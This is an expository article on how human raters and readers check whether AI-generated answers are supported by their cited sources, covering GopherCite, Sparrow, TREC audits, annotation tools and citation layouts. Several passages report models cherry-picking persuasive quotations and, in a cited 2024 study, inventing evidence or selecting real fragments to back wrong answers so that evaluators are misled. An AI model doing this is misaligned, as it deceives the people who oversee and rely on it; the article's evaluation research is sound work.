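The two sets also had different raters, so the harder questions may not explain the whole 13-point gap. The ELI5 questions were easier than usual for the forum because Menick and colleagues kept only those whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which favoured clear questions answerable from a source.

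The scores are also easy to mistake for accuracy. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, that it answers fact-seeking questions correctly and with satisfactory evidence about 80% of the time. But the raters had judged whether answers were plausible and supported by the evidence. When AXRP's interviewer asked Irving how many of the approved answers were correct, he had no figure, though he thought false ones were quite infrequent. That may be true of ordinary search queries, but it was not true of TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions.

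*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) adapted the design for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Raters saw an unfinished conversation and several possible replies, and picked the best. If Sparrow had searched the web, the screen showed the search result beside the reply as evidence. Sparrow received this text before writing its reply, whereas GopherCite chose its quotation after writing its answer.

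When Sparrow gave evidence, raters judged its answers plausible and supported 78% of the time. But Glaese and colleagues report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement was faithful to the evidence, which limits how much it helps to show them the passage.

### What the ratings trained

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on the raters' final choice between two answers, leaving out most of what the raters recorded. They also merged "much better" with "better". They tried training the model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy, possibly because raters could skip those ratings on most comparisons. The reward model therefore had to learn how much an unsupported claim mattered from pairs of whole answers that differed in many other ways.

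Menick and colleagues used the judgments of support directly. They fine-tuned GopherCite only on answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported. They also trained the reward model to predict two things at once, the rater's preference and whether an answer had earned both ticks, by minimising the average of two errors:

L = ½ × (L_preference + L_ticks)

Each error is small when the model assigns a high probability to the rater's choice, and grows quickly as that probability falls. A reward model trained on preferences alone learns only that one answer beat another. With the second term, it also learns whether the winner was good enough, which matters when both answers are bad.

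A program, rather than raters, produced about one in six of the training pairs. It generated these 5,817 pairs from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. In some pairs, the program turned a claim into a question and showed the answers "yes" and "no" with the same quotation. In others, it gave the same answer twice, once with the real evidence and once with random sentences, so that only the quotation made one better. The researchers rated 50 of the generated pairs themselves and agreed with the program on 87%.

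Both reward models received roughly the same evidence as the raters. WebGPT's received the question, the answer and the extracts, some of them shortened, with their page titles and domain names. GopherCite's did not receive the rest of the quoted document.

Withholding a document from the reward model makes sense even when the system already has it, because the model learns to predict what raters decided. If its input included contradictions that the raters never saw, those decisions would train it to ignore them. The extra text becomes useful only if raters see it too. Irving made the converse point to AXRP, that any help a future system gives the rater should also go to the reward model.

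Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised the share of plausible and supported answers on Natural Questions from 50.4% to 80.0%. Menick and colleagues also used its score to decide when GopherCite should reply "I don't know". When the system attempted only the roughly 70% of questions whose answers scored highest, raters approved more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5.

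All these gains are in approval from people who saw only the quotation. The reward model gives an honest quotation and a misleading one the same score if the words on the screen are the same. Picking the best of 64 also gives the system 64 chances to find a persuasive quotation. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing.

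Later work suggests that a model's evidence can mislead evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model's arguments before and after training on human feedback. Both versions made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions, such as false statistics, more convincing. Requiring models to quote sources verbatim would block invented quotations, but not another tactic in the same study, in which models picked real fragments of a reference passage to support wrong answers. This tactic made checking hard even for evaluators who compared the evidence with the passage.

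### Which checks the screens removed

Both screens made some of the rater's seven checks easier and removed others from the task. The removed checks couldn't influence the ratings or the model trained on them.

| Check | WebGPT | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists and opens | Software had already fetched the page | Software had already fetched the page |
| 2. The rater can find the passage | Extract supplied with the answer | Quotation beside the answer |
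| 3. The words are in the source | A program matched them | A program restricted quotations to source text |
| 4. They support the whole claim | Rater marked each claim, though usually by choice | Rater judged the whole answer at once |
| 5. The context doesn't change the meaning | No duty to read beyond the extract | Removed by instruction |
| 6. The source is reliable | Rater judged each source, though usually by choice | Removed by instruction |
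| 7. No contrary or missing evidence matters | No duty to search | Removed by instruction |

Software handled the first three checks in both systems, and both screens made check 4 easier by giving raters quick access to the evidence. GopherCite's raters had less to read, while WebGPT's could record exactly which claim had failed.

GopherCite's raters had less to do on the remaining checks because the researchers excluded those questions. Raters could not use outside tools, so they could not read the rest of the source page or look for contrary evidence elsewhere. Wikipedia was assumed to be correct, so no one examined its reliability. The only remaining safeguard was the rule against approving an answer that the rater knew to be false.

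The assumption about Wikipedia didn't fit all of GopherCite's evidence, because the system also quoted from the wider web. When asked why Swiss watches are so sought after, it answered that they cover the entire price range, and quoted a page titled "FH". Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The quotation includes the claim about price range but doesn't give it as the reason people seek out the watches, so the answer arguably fails check 4.

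It also has a problem with check 6. FH is the abbreviation of the Swiss watch industry's trade federation, which presumably published the page and has an interest in praising its members' products. A rater who saw only those two letters had little chance of noticing that interest. WebGPT recorded the domain name with each extract, which would have given a rater more information about the source.

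When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite with Reddit answers that contained links, they merged each GopherCite claim and its quotation into ordinary text with a web address. For this comparison, they let raters consider how reliable each page seemed from its address or title, but not open the page. They also dropped the "supported" box, which made no sense without a separate quotation. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9% of the time, and often chose based on structure instead of content. One commented that it was hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

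It can be reasonable not to ask raters for further checks. Raters who all see the same evidence are more likely to agree, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can find a supporting quotation doesn't need them to investigate Wikipedia. Irving described GopherCite as an attempt to isolate the skill of giving one quotation before building systems that give several and let an opponent reply with others. Omitting checks becomes risky when a developer treats the scores as a measure of truth or trains heavily on them.

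Raters can do some of these checks themselves if the developer accepts slower work. In their more recent study, Jain and colleagues let raters research each sentence online and rate it "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Disputed" or "Unsupported", so a rater could record that two sources conflicted. GopherCite's instructions would have prevented the rater from looking for the second source.

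## Annotation tools that judge support sentence by sentence

Raters using the WebGPT and GopherCite interfaces ultimately chose between two answers. Researchers who only want to measure how often sources support an answer can omit that comparison. Their tools show the rater one answer, or one sentence from it, with its source, and the rater assigns a label. The researchers then count the labels to score each system.

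### Hiding the source at first

Many of these tools use a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) say a statement passes if a typical reader would accept it with the words "According to the source" in front of it.

The test applies to what the statement means in context. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The rater has to judge the full claim, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date is enough to support it, because the rater can work out his age from the two dates.

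The Google researchers split the rating screen into two stages. In the first, the rater saw the system's output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and judged whether all the information in the output was understandable. If it was, the rater saw the source in the second stage and judged whether it fully supported all of that information. The rater had to answer no if the output had misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

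The first stage hid the source because a rater who can see it tends to use it to work out what an ambiguous sentence must mean, and then finds that the source supports the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues considered this stage crucial for keeping raters strict.

Nine full-time raters judged the outputs, five per output, and their agreement was fairly high. The table below also includes Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that corrects for chance.

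| Type of output | Understandable: pairs of ratings that agreed | Alpha | Supported: pairs of ratings that agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Answers in conversation (QReCC dataset) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Answers in conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia dataset) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

The AIS raters agreed more about whether sources supported an answer than WebGPT's raters did about which answer was better. This is consistent with Nakano and colleagues' argument for judging support, but the AIS raters also had more training and a simpler question.

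Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Two of the researchers rated 50 examples from each of two tasks, and the regular raters agreed with them less than with each other. Alpha between the two groups for support was 0.61 on news summaries and 0.54 on QReCC. It was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for whether the summaries were understandable. The regular raters were usually more lenient.

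The annotators were plainly reading the sources, however. On QReCC, they marked 87–88% of the understandable answers as supported when a fine-tuned model generated them with the source document as input, and 22–25% when it generated them without it.

Raters became much faster with practice. Rating a conversational answer took 375 seconds in the pilot, when raters had to justify each rating in writing, and 73 seconds by the end. Rating a news summary still took 264 seconds, probably because the rater had a whole article to read.

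### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the "according to" test to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They sent each system 1,450 queries and had 34 crowdworkers rate the answers in three steps:

1. The rater read the answer without its citations and scored its fluency and usefulness.
2. The screen listed the answer's sentences, and the rater unticked any that didn't need a citation. Questions to the user didn't need one, but every statement about the world did, even "The sky is blue".
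3. For each remaining sentence, the rater opened each cited page and judged whether it gave full, partial or no support. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also judged whether they fully supported it together.

The second step set a stricter standard than WebGPT's, which didn't require support for common knowledge. Raters also had to find the relevant passage in each web page themselves. They took about four minutes to judge an answer with citations. Three people rated each of 250 answers, and pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time about whether a citation supported its sentence.

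The audit produced two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that have full support:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need a citation

Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. P is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

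The following answer about a lighthouse is invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Citations | What the cited pages establish |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1884. | A | The opening year |
| It is 31 metres tall and has run automatically since 1990. | B, C | B gives the height and C the date of automation |
| Visitors can climb it free of charge in summer. | D | Visitors can climb it in summer |
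| Its light is visible for 20 miles. | None | Nothing |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Citation A counts towards F, and B and C count towards P. D doesn't count because its sentence remains unsupported. Citation precision is therefore (1 + 2) / 4, or 75%.

Those scores happen to be close to the real averages of 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. Across systems, recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

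Systems with more precise citations tended to seem less useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it was based on the averages of only four systems. Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, which made its sentences easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

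### Audits in 2025 and 2026

A larger human audit came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the raters. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tested systems that find documents and write answers from them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 11,000 human judgments of 45 submissions on 36 topics.

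NIST's raters compared one answer sentence with one cited passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose from three levels:

- Full support means that the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support means that it supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support means that the passage is irrelevant and supports none of it.

On the 22 topics where raters worked without help, they found full support 41% of the time, partial support 25% and no support 35%. These figures don't directly measure progress since 2023. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget covered judging only the first, so the scores exclude any support in the others.

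Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept the three levels and again had raters judge only the first citation, but used longer questions. They also compared the human labels with those of an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B. The two sets of labels produced similar system rankings but differed more on individual questions.

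Other audits give very different failure rates because they measure different things. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) summarises two by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The first tested whether ChatGPT Search could identify the sources of quotations, and it was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. A 2025 follow-up found that AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time. These tests mainly check whether the system found the right page, which a rater has to establish before judging support.

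The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports a much lower figure from Xu and colleagues, who classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. It warns of limitations in how they retrieved and judged the evidence. The 11% also can't be compared with the 48.5% of sentences that failed Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit, because Xu and colleagues split answers into very small claims. A missing detail fails only one of several claims under their method, but a whole sentence in the audit.

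### Editing a model's label

Thakur and colleagues also tested whether raters could start from a model's judgment. On 14 more topics, the screen showed the label GPT-4o had chosen, and the rater could keep or change it.

| Condition | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 22 topics | Raters | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| From scratch, 22 topics | GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
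| Editing, 14 topics | Raters | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| Editing, 14 topics | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

The raters' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when the raters worked from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. Corrected for chance using the label counts above, agreement was about 0.33 and 0.57. The two conditions used different topics, so easier topics could account for some of the increase.

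Raters might have agreed with the model more because it misled them or because it helped them. To find out who was right, the researchers asked another person to rejudge 537 cases where a rater and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the from-scratch topics, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31%. For the edited topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

The original raters often missed text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One rater marked a sentence giving two singers' ages as unsupported, although the passage stated both. Less often, raters marked full support where the passage had none, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o's mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and choosing partial support when the passage only shared the sentence's theme.

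A model's label could therefore improve a tired rater's work by prompting the rater to reread the passage. But the second review sampled only cases where the rater's label differed from the model's, so it can't measure how often raters accepted a wrong suggestion. The study also relied on one extra judge and didn't report how long either condition took.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides better evidence on steering. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of tags from a model, and some saw the model's tags already highlighted on the form.

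A majority of workers applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. The share of proposed tags that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Telling workers that the tags came from an AI didn't prevent these increases.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 seconds with the highlighted tags, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted workers still felt more confident. Annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) also reported feeling over 60% less exhausted when a model supplied labels and explanations.

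Choosing a theme is more subjective than judging support, so the pull of a suggested label may be weaker when a rater can check it against a passage. In both tasks, though, a developer who grades a model against labels it suggested will overestimate the model. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average accuracy score (F1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own tags hadn't changed.

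One remedy is to ask for the rater's judgment first. The tool in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes in text, shows the model's label only after the rater has chosen one. The rater can then reconsider, and the researchers still have an independent label. This saves no effort on the first reading, but it may help the rater notice text they overlooked.

Another approach is to divide the judging between people and a model. In a related TREC track, raters judged some pairs of sentences and documents, and GPT-5 Mini labelled the remaining 7,961. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81 on 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. The model still introduces errors, but they don't influence the raters.

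### Making raters mark the evidence

Some tools ask raters to mark the words that justify their label. When raters in Liu and colleagues' study chose full or partial support, they had to copy the smallest set of sentences that supported the statement. A rater who has to produce the evidence can't rely on memory, so this requirement would prevent one of the errors in the TREC study. It wouldn't prevent the more common one, because raters who chose "no support" had nothing to copy. Having to copy sentences for the other labels may even have encouraged that choice.

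Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without copying, so we can't tell from their 82% agreement whether copying helped. In other studies, agreement on the marks themselves varies widely. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators highlighted the words in short sentence pairs that supported a given explanation. The text they both marked made up 89% of the text that either marked. Their overlap with the dataset's original highlights was only 66% and 71%.

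Longer and more technical texts are harder to annotate. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) found low agreement between legal experts who marked the passages behind human rights judgments. Low agreement scores may exaggerate the disagreement about support, because two people can choose the same key sentence but include different amounts of surrounding text. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that this difference in surrounding text explained most disagreements between language models selecting evidence from scientific papers.

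Marking text can also record conflicts that a single label can't show. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators marked supporting text in red and contradicting text in blue before they labelled the claim. If a document contained both, the researchers could classify its evidence as disputed. Chance-corrected agreement on the marks averaged only 0.36.

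*CiteEval* (2025) shows raters up to ten passages that the system retrieved and has them edit a sentence's citations before rating the originals. A rater who thinks a citation is poor may therefore have to look for a better one, so the rating can take into account evidence that the system did not cite.

Software can highlight the evidence in advance, but highlights didn't improve agreement between raters in an experiment in *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). Raters checked summaries of long stories for planted errors. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 without highlights and 0.63 when the researchers had highlighted the best supporting sentences by hand.

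The tool in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) pre-fills a suggested evidence span and a suggested wording of the claim, which annotators correct using only the displayed passage. They don't have to search for the evidence, but the suggestions can bias their judgment, as a pre-filled label can.

### Partial support

The middle level, partial support, causes much of the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), three annotators agreed most often on evidence that fully supported an answer and less often on partial support and contradiction. They often confused partial support with irrelevance, because telling the two apart requires breaking the answer and the evidence into small facts and comparing those facts.

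The label also doesn't record what is missing, so a sentence with nine supported details and one unsupported detail gets the same label as a sentence with one supported detail and nine unsupported ones. Thakur and colleagues score both as half supported, while the RAGTIME track scores both as unsupported because the label doesn't show which information the document lacks.

The scale is also poorly suited to contradiction. TREC defines "no support" as an irrelevant passage, so raters have no label for a passage that contradicts the sentence. Liu and colleagues offered a separate option for pages that both supported and refuted a statement, but they grouped pages that only refuted it with irrelevant ones.

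Smaller units can solve some of these problems. Krishna and colleagues split summaries into clauses and asked raters for a yes or no on each. Compared with rating the whole summary at once, this reduced the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles, on a 100-point scale. Part of that reduction comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers, which evens out individual slips. The whole-summary ratings for stories also came from an earlier study with different raters.

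Judging every clause takes longer, but raters can judge a sample instead. Scores from a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, though the spread between raters rose by 30–40%.

### Pronouns and names

A sentence taken out of its paragraph may not contain a complete claim. Liu and colleagues' guidelines give the example "Yes, it is wrong", from an answer about exaggerating in letters of recommendation. Their raters could see the question and the full response, and had to work out what "it" meant before opening the source. The TREC tool showed only the sentence and the passage, but raters worked through one topic at a time, so they had some context.

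The source can be ambiguous in the same way. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the answer named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, while the retrieved passage said only "mayer". The regular raters accepted the answer, but the two researchers did not. The founder probably was John Mayer, since the passage also mentioned John Mayer merchandise, but a stricter rule would require the source to identify him clearly. Rashkin and colleagues added rules about first names, surnames and place names to their instructions.

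Highlighting can make this worse by drawing attention away from the sentence that introduces the person. One rater in Krishna and colleagues' study complained that even relevant highlights sometimes left out a character's name. Most of the surveyed raters said they needed to read the whole document.

### Claims that need several sources

A sentence can combine facts from two pages, neither of which supports it alone. Liu and colleagues therefore asked about the citations together as well as separately. *MedCite* (2025) does the same for medical answers, with raters judging the citations together for recall and separately for precision.

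Other tools give such sentences less credit. In the invented lighthouse answer, the second sentence takes the height from B and the date of automation from C, and Liu and colleagues' method counts it as fully supported. TREC's main track would judge only B and give the sentence half a point. RAGTIME would fail it, because every cited document must support the whole sentence alone. Under RAGTIME's rule, only the first of the four sentences would pass, so the share of supported sentences would be 25%, compared with 50% under Liu and colleagues' method.

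The RAGTIME rule is quick to apply because the rater never has to consider two documents at once. However, it penalises a system for synthesising sources, which is often the reason for using one. A developer could also raise a system's score by removing a useful second citation.

Combining facts from a source sometimes requires arithmetic and background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a rater has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

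Two sentences can also each match the source but misrepresent it together, for example by putting events in the wrong order. A rater who sees one sentence at a time would mark both as supported. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge each summary as a whole.

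## Where the source appears on the screen

Raters in Liu and colleagues' audit had to open each cited web page and find the relevant passage themselves, while NIST's raters for TREC saw the passage next to the sentence. Most chatbots and search tools use a layout between these two. The layout affects how many steps a reader takes to reach a passage and how much surrounding text they see when they get there.

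The invented lighthouse answer from the previous section shows why both matter. It says visitors can climb the lighthouse for free in summer and cites page D for this, but page D doesn't mention a price.

### A link to the whole page

The simplest citation links to the beginning of the source. The reader looks for the passage by scrolling or searching for a likely word, reads it, and goes back to the answer to compare the two. The reader can judge the passage in the context of the whole source, but usually can't see the answer while reading it.

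With this layout, an unsupported claim takes more work to check than a supported one. A reader can stop after finding a sentence that supports the claim, but has to read all of page D to conclude that it doesn't mention a price. A hurried reader may well give up sooner. TREC's raters missed relevant text even in short passages.

### A link that scrolls to the passage

A link can also take the reader straight to the passage. The usual method is a text fragment, an instruction at the end of a web address that gives some of the words on the page. A link to the sentence that GopherCite quoted about Castleford could end like this:

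`#:~:text=Castleford%20is%20home,Castleford%20Tigers`

Each `%20` stands for a space. When the reader clicks, the browser finds the first appearance of the opening words and the next appearance of the closing words after them. It then highlights the whole passage and scrolls to it. WebGPT's shorthand for long quotations also identified a passage by its opening and closing words.

The reader reaches the passage in one click and sees it within the full page. On page D, the highlight would fall on the sentence about climbing in summer, and the reader could check the neighbouring sentences for a price.

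*Boldly link where no one has linked before*, a guide on web.dev, Google's site for web developers, explains that a fragment with too few words can highlight the wrong text. In one example, the fragment gives only the first and last words of the passage, and the highlight stops too early because the last word also appears earlier in the section. The person or program creating the link can prevent this by including more words from the passage, and can also add the words just before and after it, which the browser uses to find the right place but doesn't highlight.

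Sometimes the browser finds no match. The page may have changed, the opening words may run across a break between two blocks of text, or the passage may sit inside an embedded frame, which the browser doesn't search. Websites can also turn the feature off. The page then opens with no highlight, and the reader can't tell whether the quotation was false or the link failed.

The interface that supplied the link can't detect whether the browser found the linked text, because browsers are supposed to hide this from other sites. Otherwise, a hostile site could link to the words "Log Out" on a dating service's page to discover whether a visitor was logged in there.

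Chrome introduced text fragments in 2020, but other browsers took longer. TidBITS's *Text Fragments Enable Deep Linking on Web Pages* (2025) dates full support in Safari to December 2024, and reports that Brave still treated text fragment links as ordinary links in April 2025. Text fragments remain rare, appearing in about 0.078% of page loads according to Web Platform DX's *Scroll to text fragment*, a page that tracks browser support. Google's search engine uses them for featured snippets, the extracts it shows as quick answers to some searches.

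One URL can contain several text fragments. This would suit a claim that depends on two distant sentences, because the browser would highlight both and leave the text between them in place, whereas a quotation with an ellipsis would omit it.

### A card that appears on hover

With a hover card, the reader points at a citation and a small box appears with details of the source. The answer stays on the screen, and the box disappears when the pointer moves away.

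The text the developer puts in the card determines what the reader can check without opening the page. A card with only the page's title does little more than identify the source. If the card showed page D's sentence about summer visits, the reader could see that the sentence doesn't support "free of charge", but would have to open the page to find out whether it gives a price elsewhere.

Cards usually appear one at a time, so a reader checking the lighthouse answer's second sentence, which relies on two pages, has to remember one card while reading the other. Hovering also requires a pointer, which phones don't have.

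### A list below the answer or a panel beside it

When an answer lists its sources at the end, as in a bibliography, the reader notes the citation's number, scrolls down to the matching entry, reads the title and any extract, and scrolls back. A collapsible list takes up less room but needs another click to open. In a long conversation, each answer has its own list, so older lists move further out of view.

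A side panel keeps the sources next to the answer. The reader only has to look across, provided that the right entry is level with the claim. This is difficult to arrange when several citations share a line. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, built a panel whose software treats the problem as one of optimisation. Each source has a card with a height h and an ideal position t, level with its citation. The software chooses the actual positions y that minimise the total weighted distance from the ideal ones:

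Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − tᵢ)²

Neighbouring cards must also stay at least a gap g apart:

yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ ≥ (hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁) / 2 + g

Suppose two citations share a line, and their cards are 100 pixels tall with a minimum gap of 10. The centres of the cards must be 110 pixels apart, so with equal weights the software moves one card up 55 pixels and the other down 55. As the reader scrolls, the weight w rises for cards near the middle of the screen, which keeps those cards closest to their citations.

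A source's card is harder to align when the answer cites that source more than once. With two citations, the card's ideal position is a weighted average of their positions, in which the second counts about 55% as much as the first. This point is roughly a third of the way from the first citation to the second, so it is level with neither.

### ChatGPT and Gemini Notebook in 2026

ChatGPT combines several of these layouts. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, as of August 2026, selecting a citation opens the source, and hovering over the citation on the desktop website shows a preview. A Sources button, when available, shows the cited sources and other relevant links. At launch, this button sat below the answer and opened a sidebar, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*.

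OpenAI advises readers to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer. Its instructions don't mention a jump to the supporting passage or a highlight, so readers may have to search the whole page. According to the instructions, the preview is available only on the desktop website, so phone users have only the full source.

The sidebar has become harder to reach for some people. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the button that opens it sometimes appeared inside a three-dot menu instead of below the answer. It was unclear whether OpenAI was testing this or rolling it out to everyone. The site predicted that very few people would make the extra click, but it had no usage data.

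Google's NotebookLM, which was renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), answers questions about sources that the user has added. According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, hovering over a citation shows the full quoted text, and selecting it takes the reader to the quotation in context. Google described the same two steps in its 2024 instructions.

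In Gemini Notebook, a reader can compare the claim with the quotation in the hover card, then click once more to see whether the surrounding text changes the quotation's meaning. ChatGPT's readers may have to find the passage before they can do either. This is probably partly because Gemini Notebook can display sources the user has supplied, while ChatGPT links to websites that OpenAI doesn't control. Text fragments, which link to specific text on a page, could help where the browser finds a match.

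Gemini Notebook doesn't always cite a passage. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that it refers to the whole document when a source is very short, which leaves the reader little text to search. The March 2026 version of Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* warned that the mobile app might limit the chat feature.

According to *Review citations and source content*, selecting a citation in Adobe's AI Assistant opens the source file with the relevant content highlighted. Adobe tells readers to review the surrounding context as well.

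Google's products for the open web are less direct. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a Sources button below the chatbot's response, which appears only if the response has links. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, have a panel of citations on the right. In September, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Thinner AI Overview Citations Panel* that Google was testing a narrower panel, and suggested that people might notice it less and click less often.

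### An experiment with four layouts

He and Liu tested how much the layout matters by having 372 people use an AI research assistant to write a short essay. The topics were universal health care, social media regulation and heritable gene editing. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with the assistant, write at least 50 words and cite at least four sources. The median participant took about 23 minutes.

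The researchers assigned each participant one of four layouts, which differed in visibility (whether readers could see the source details without taking any action) and accessibility (how close those details were to the citation in the text). All four layouts used the same cards, which showed a title, the website's name and a snippet of text, and let participants click a card or citation to read the source.

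| Average per participant | Collapsible list | Hover cards | List below the answer | Side panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Low | Low | High | High |
| Accessibility | Low | High | Low | High |
| Times pointing at a citation in the text | 18.19 | 16.60 | 10.06 | 7.97 |
| Times pointing at a source card | 5.47 | 6.18 | 26.04 | 33.09 |
| Reading sessions | 4.48 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Total reading time in seconds | 69.3 | 22.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
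| Citations in the essay | 5.42 | 5.41 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

The collapsible list produced by far the most reading sessions. He and Liu suggest that deliberately expanding content commits people to reading it. Another explanation is that these participants had to click to see anything, whereas people with hover cards could read the snippet without opening the source. In every layout, the number of reading sessions almost exactly equals the number of clicks on citations and cards, so a session seems to mean only that someone opened a source.

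Participants rarely opened a source in any layout. On average, they exchanged nearly five messages with the assistant and opened a source 0.9 times per round with the collapsible list and 0.25 times with hover cards. The assistant's answers contained about 26 citations per participant, so people with hover cards opened a source about once for every 22 citations they saw.

Reading sessions were also short. Total reading time divided by the number of sessions is about 18 seconds, both with the list below the answer and with hover cards. He and Liu report lower averages, 11.7 seconds for the list and 7.0 seconds for hover cards, probably because they count people who opened nothing as zero. They conclude that the list may support longer, uninterrupted reading, but much of the difference may come from how many people opened a source at all.

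Pointing is even harder to interpret. The side panel had 33.09 card hovers, compared with 6.18 for hover cards, but its cards were always on the screen, and a pointer could cross them on its way elsewhere. Participants could also drag cards into their essays as citations. With hover cards, pointing at a citation displayed the source, and people did that 16.60 times. These counts don't measure how often anyone compared a snippet with a claim.

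### Writing, citing and looking again

He and Liu calculated how often one type of action followed another, which gives a better picture of how the layouts worked. After writing, participants with the side panel looked at citations next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those with the collapsible list. After adding a citation, participants with hover cards went straight back to writing 39% of the time, while those with the side panel looked at more citations 50% of the time.

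He and Liu see a trade-off between hover cards, which let people deal with one source and carry on writing, and a visible panel, which encourages them to stop and look through several. The interruption may be unwelcome to an essay writer, but it might matter less to a rater, who has no essay to get back to.

The list below the answer became less useful as conversations got longer. Participants used its citations far less after the fourth message, although they kept writing at about the same pace. He and Liu plausibly blame the effort of returning to lists under earlier answers. However, 61% of participants stopped after the four compulsory messages, so the later figures cover only those who carried on.

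### When the answer has many citations

He and Liu used a language model, GPT-5.1, to score the essays for six critical thinking skills, such as combining several sources and judging the strength of evidence. They then modelled how the scores varied with the layout and with the number of citations in the assistant's answers. The side panel did worse than the collapsible list when there were few citations and gained on it as the number rose. For combining sources, the estimated gap between them was:

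side panel score − collapsible list score = −1.53 + 0.07 × citations

The gap is in the model's own units, but a positive gap means the panel did better. If the model used the raw number of citations, the gap is −0.83 at 10 citations, zero at about 22 and +1.27 at 40. The average participant saw about 26 citations, only slightly more than the number at which the two layouts did equally well.

He and Liu think the panel acts as an external memory when there are many sources, but divides the reader's attention needlessly when there are few. The clearest gain from hover cards was in judging the strength of evidence, where their advantage over the collapsible list grew by 0.08 with each additional citation. The researchers attribute this to each card presenting one source by itself.

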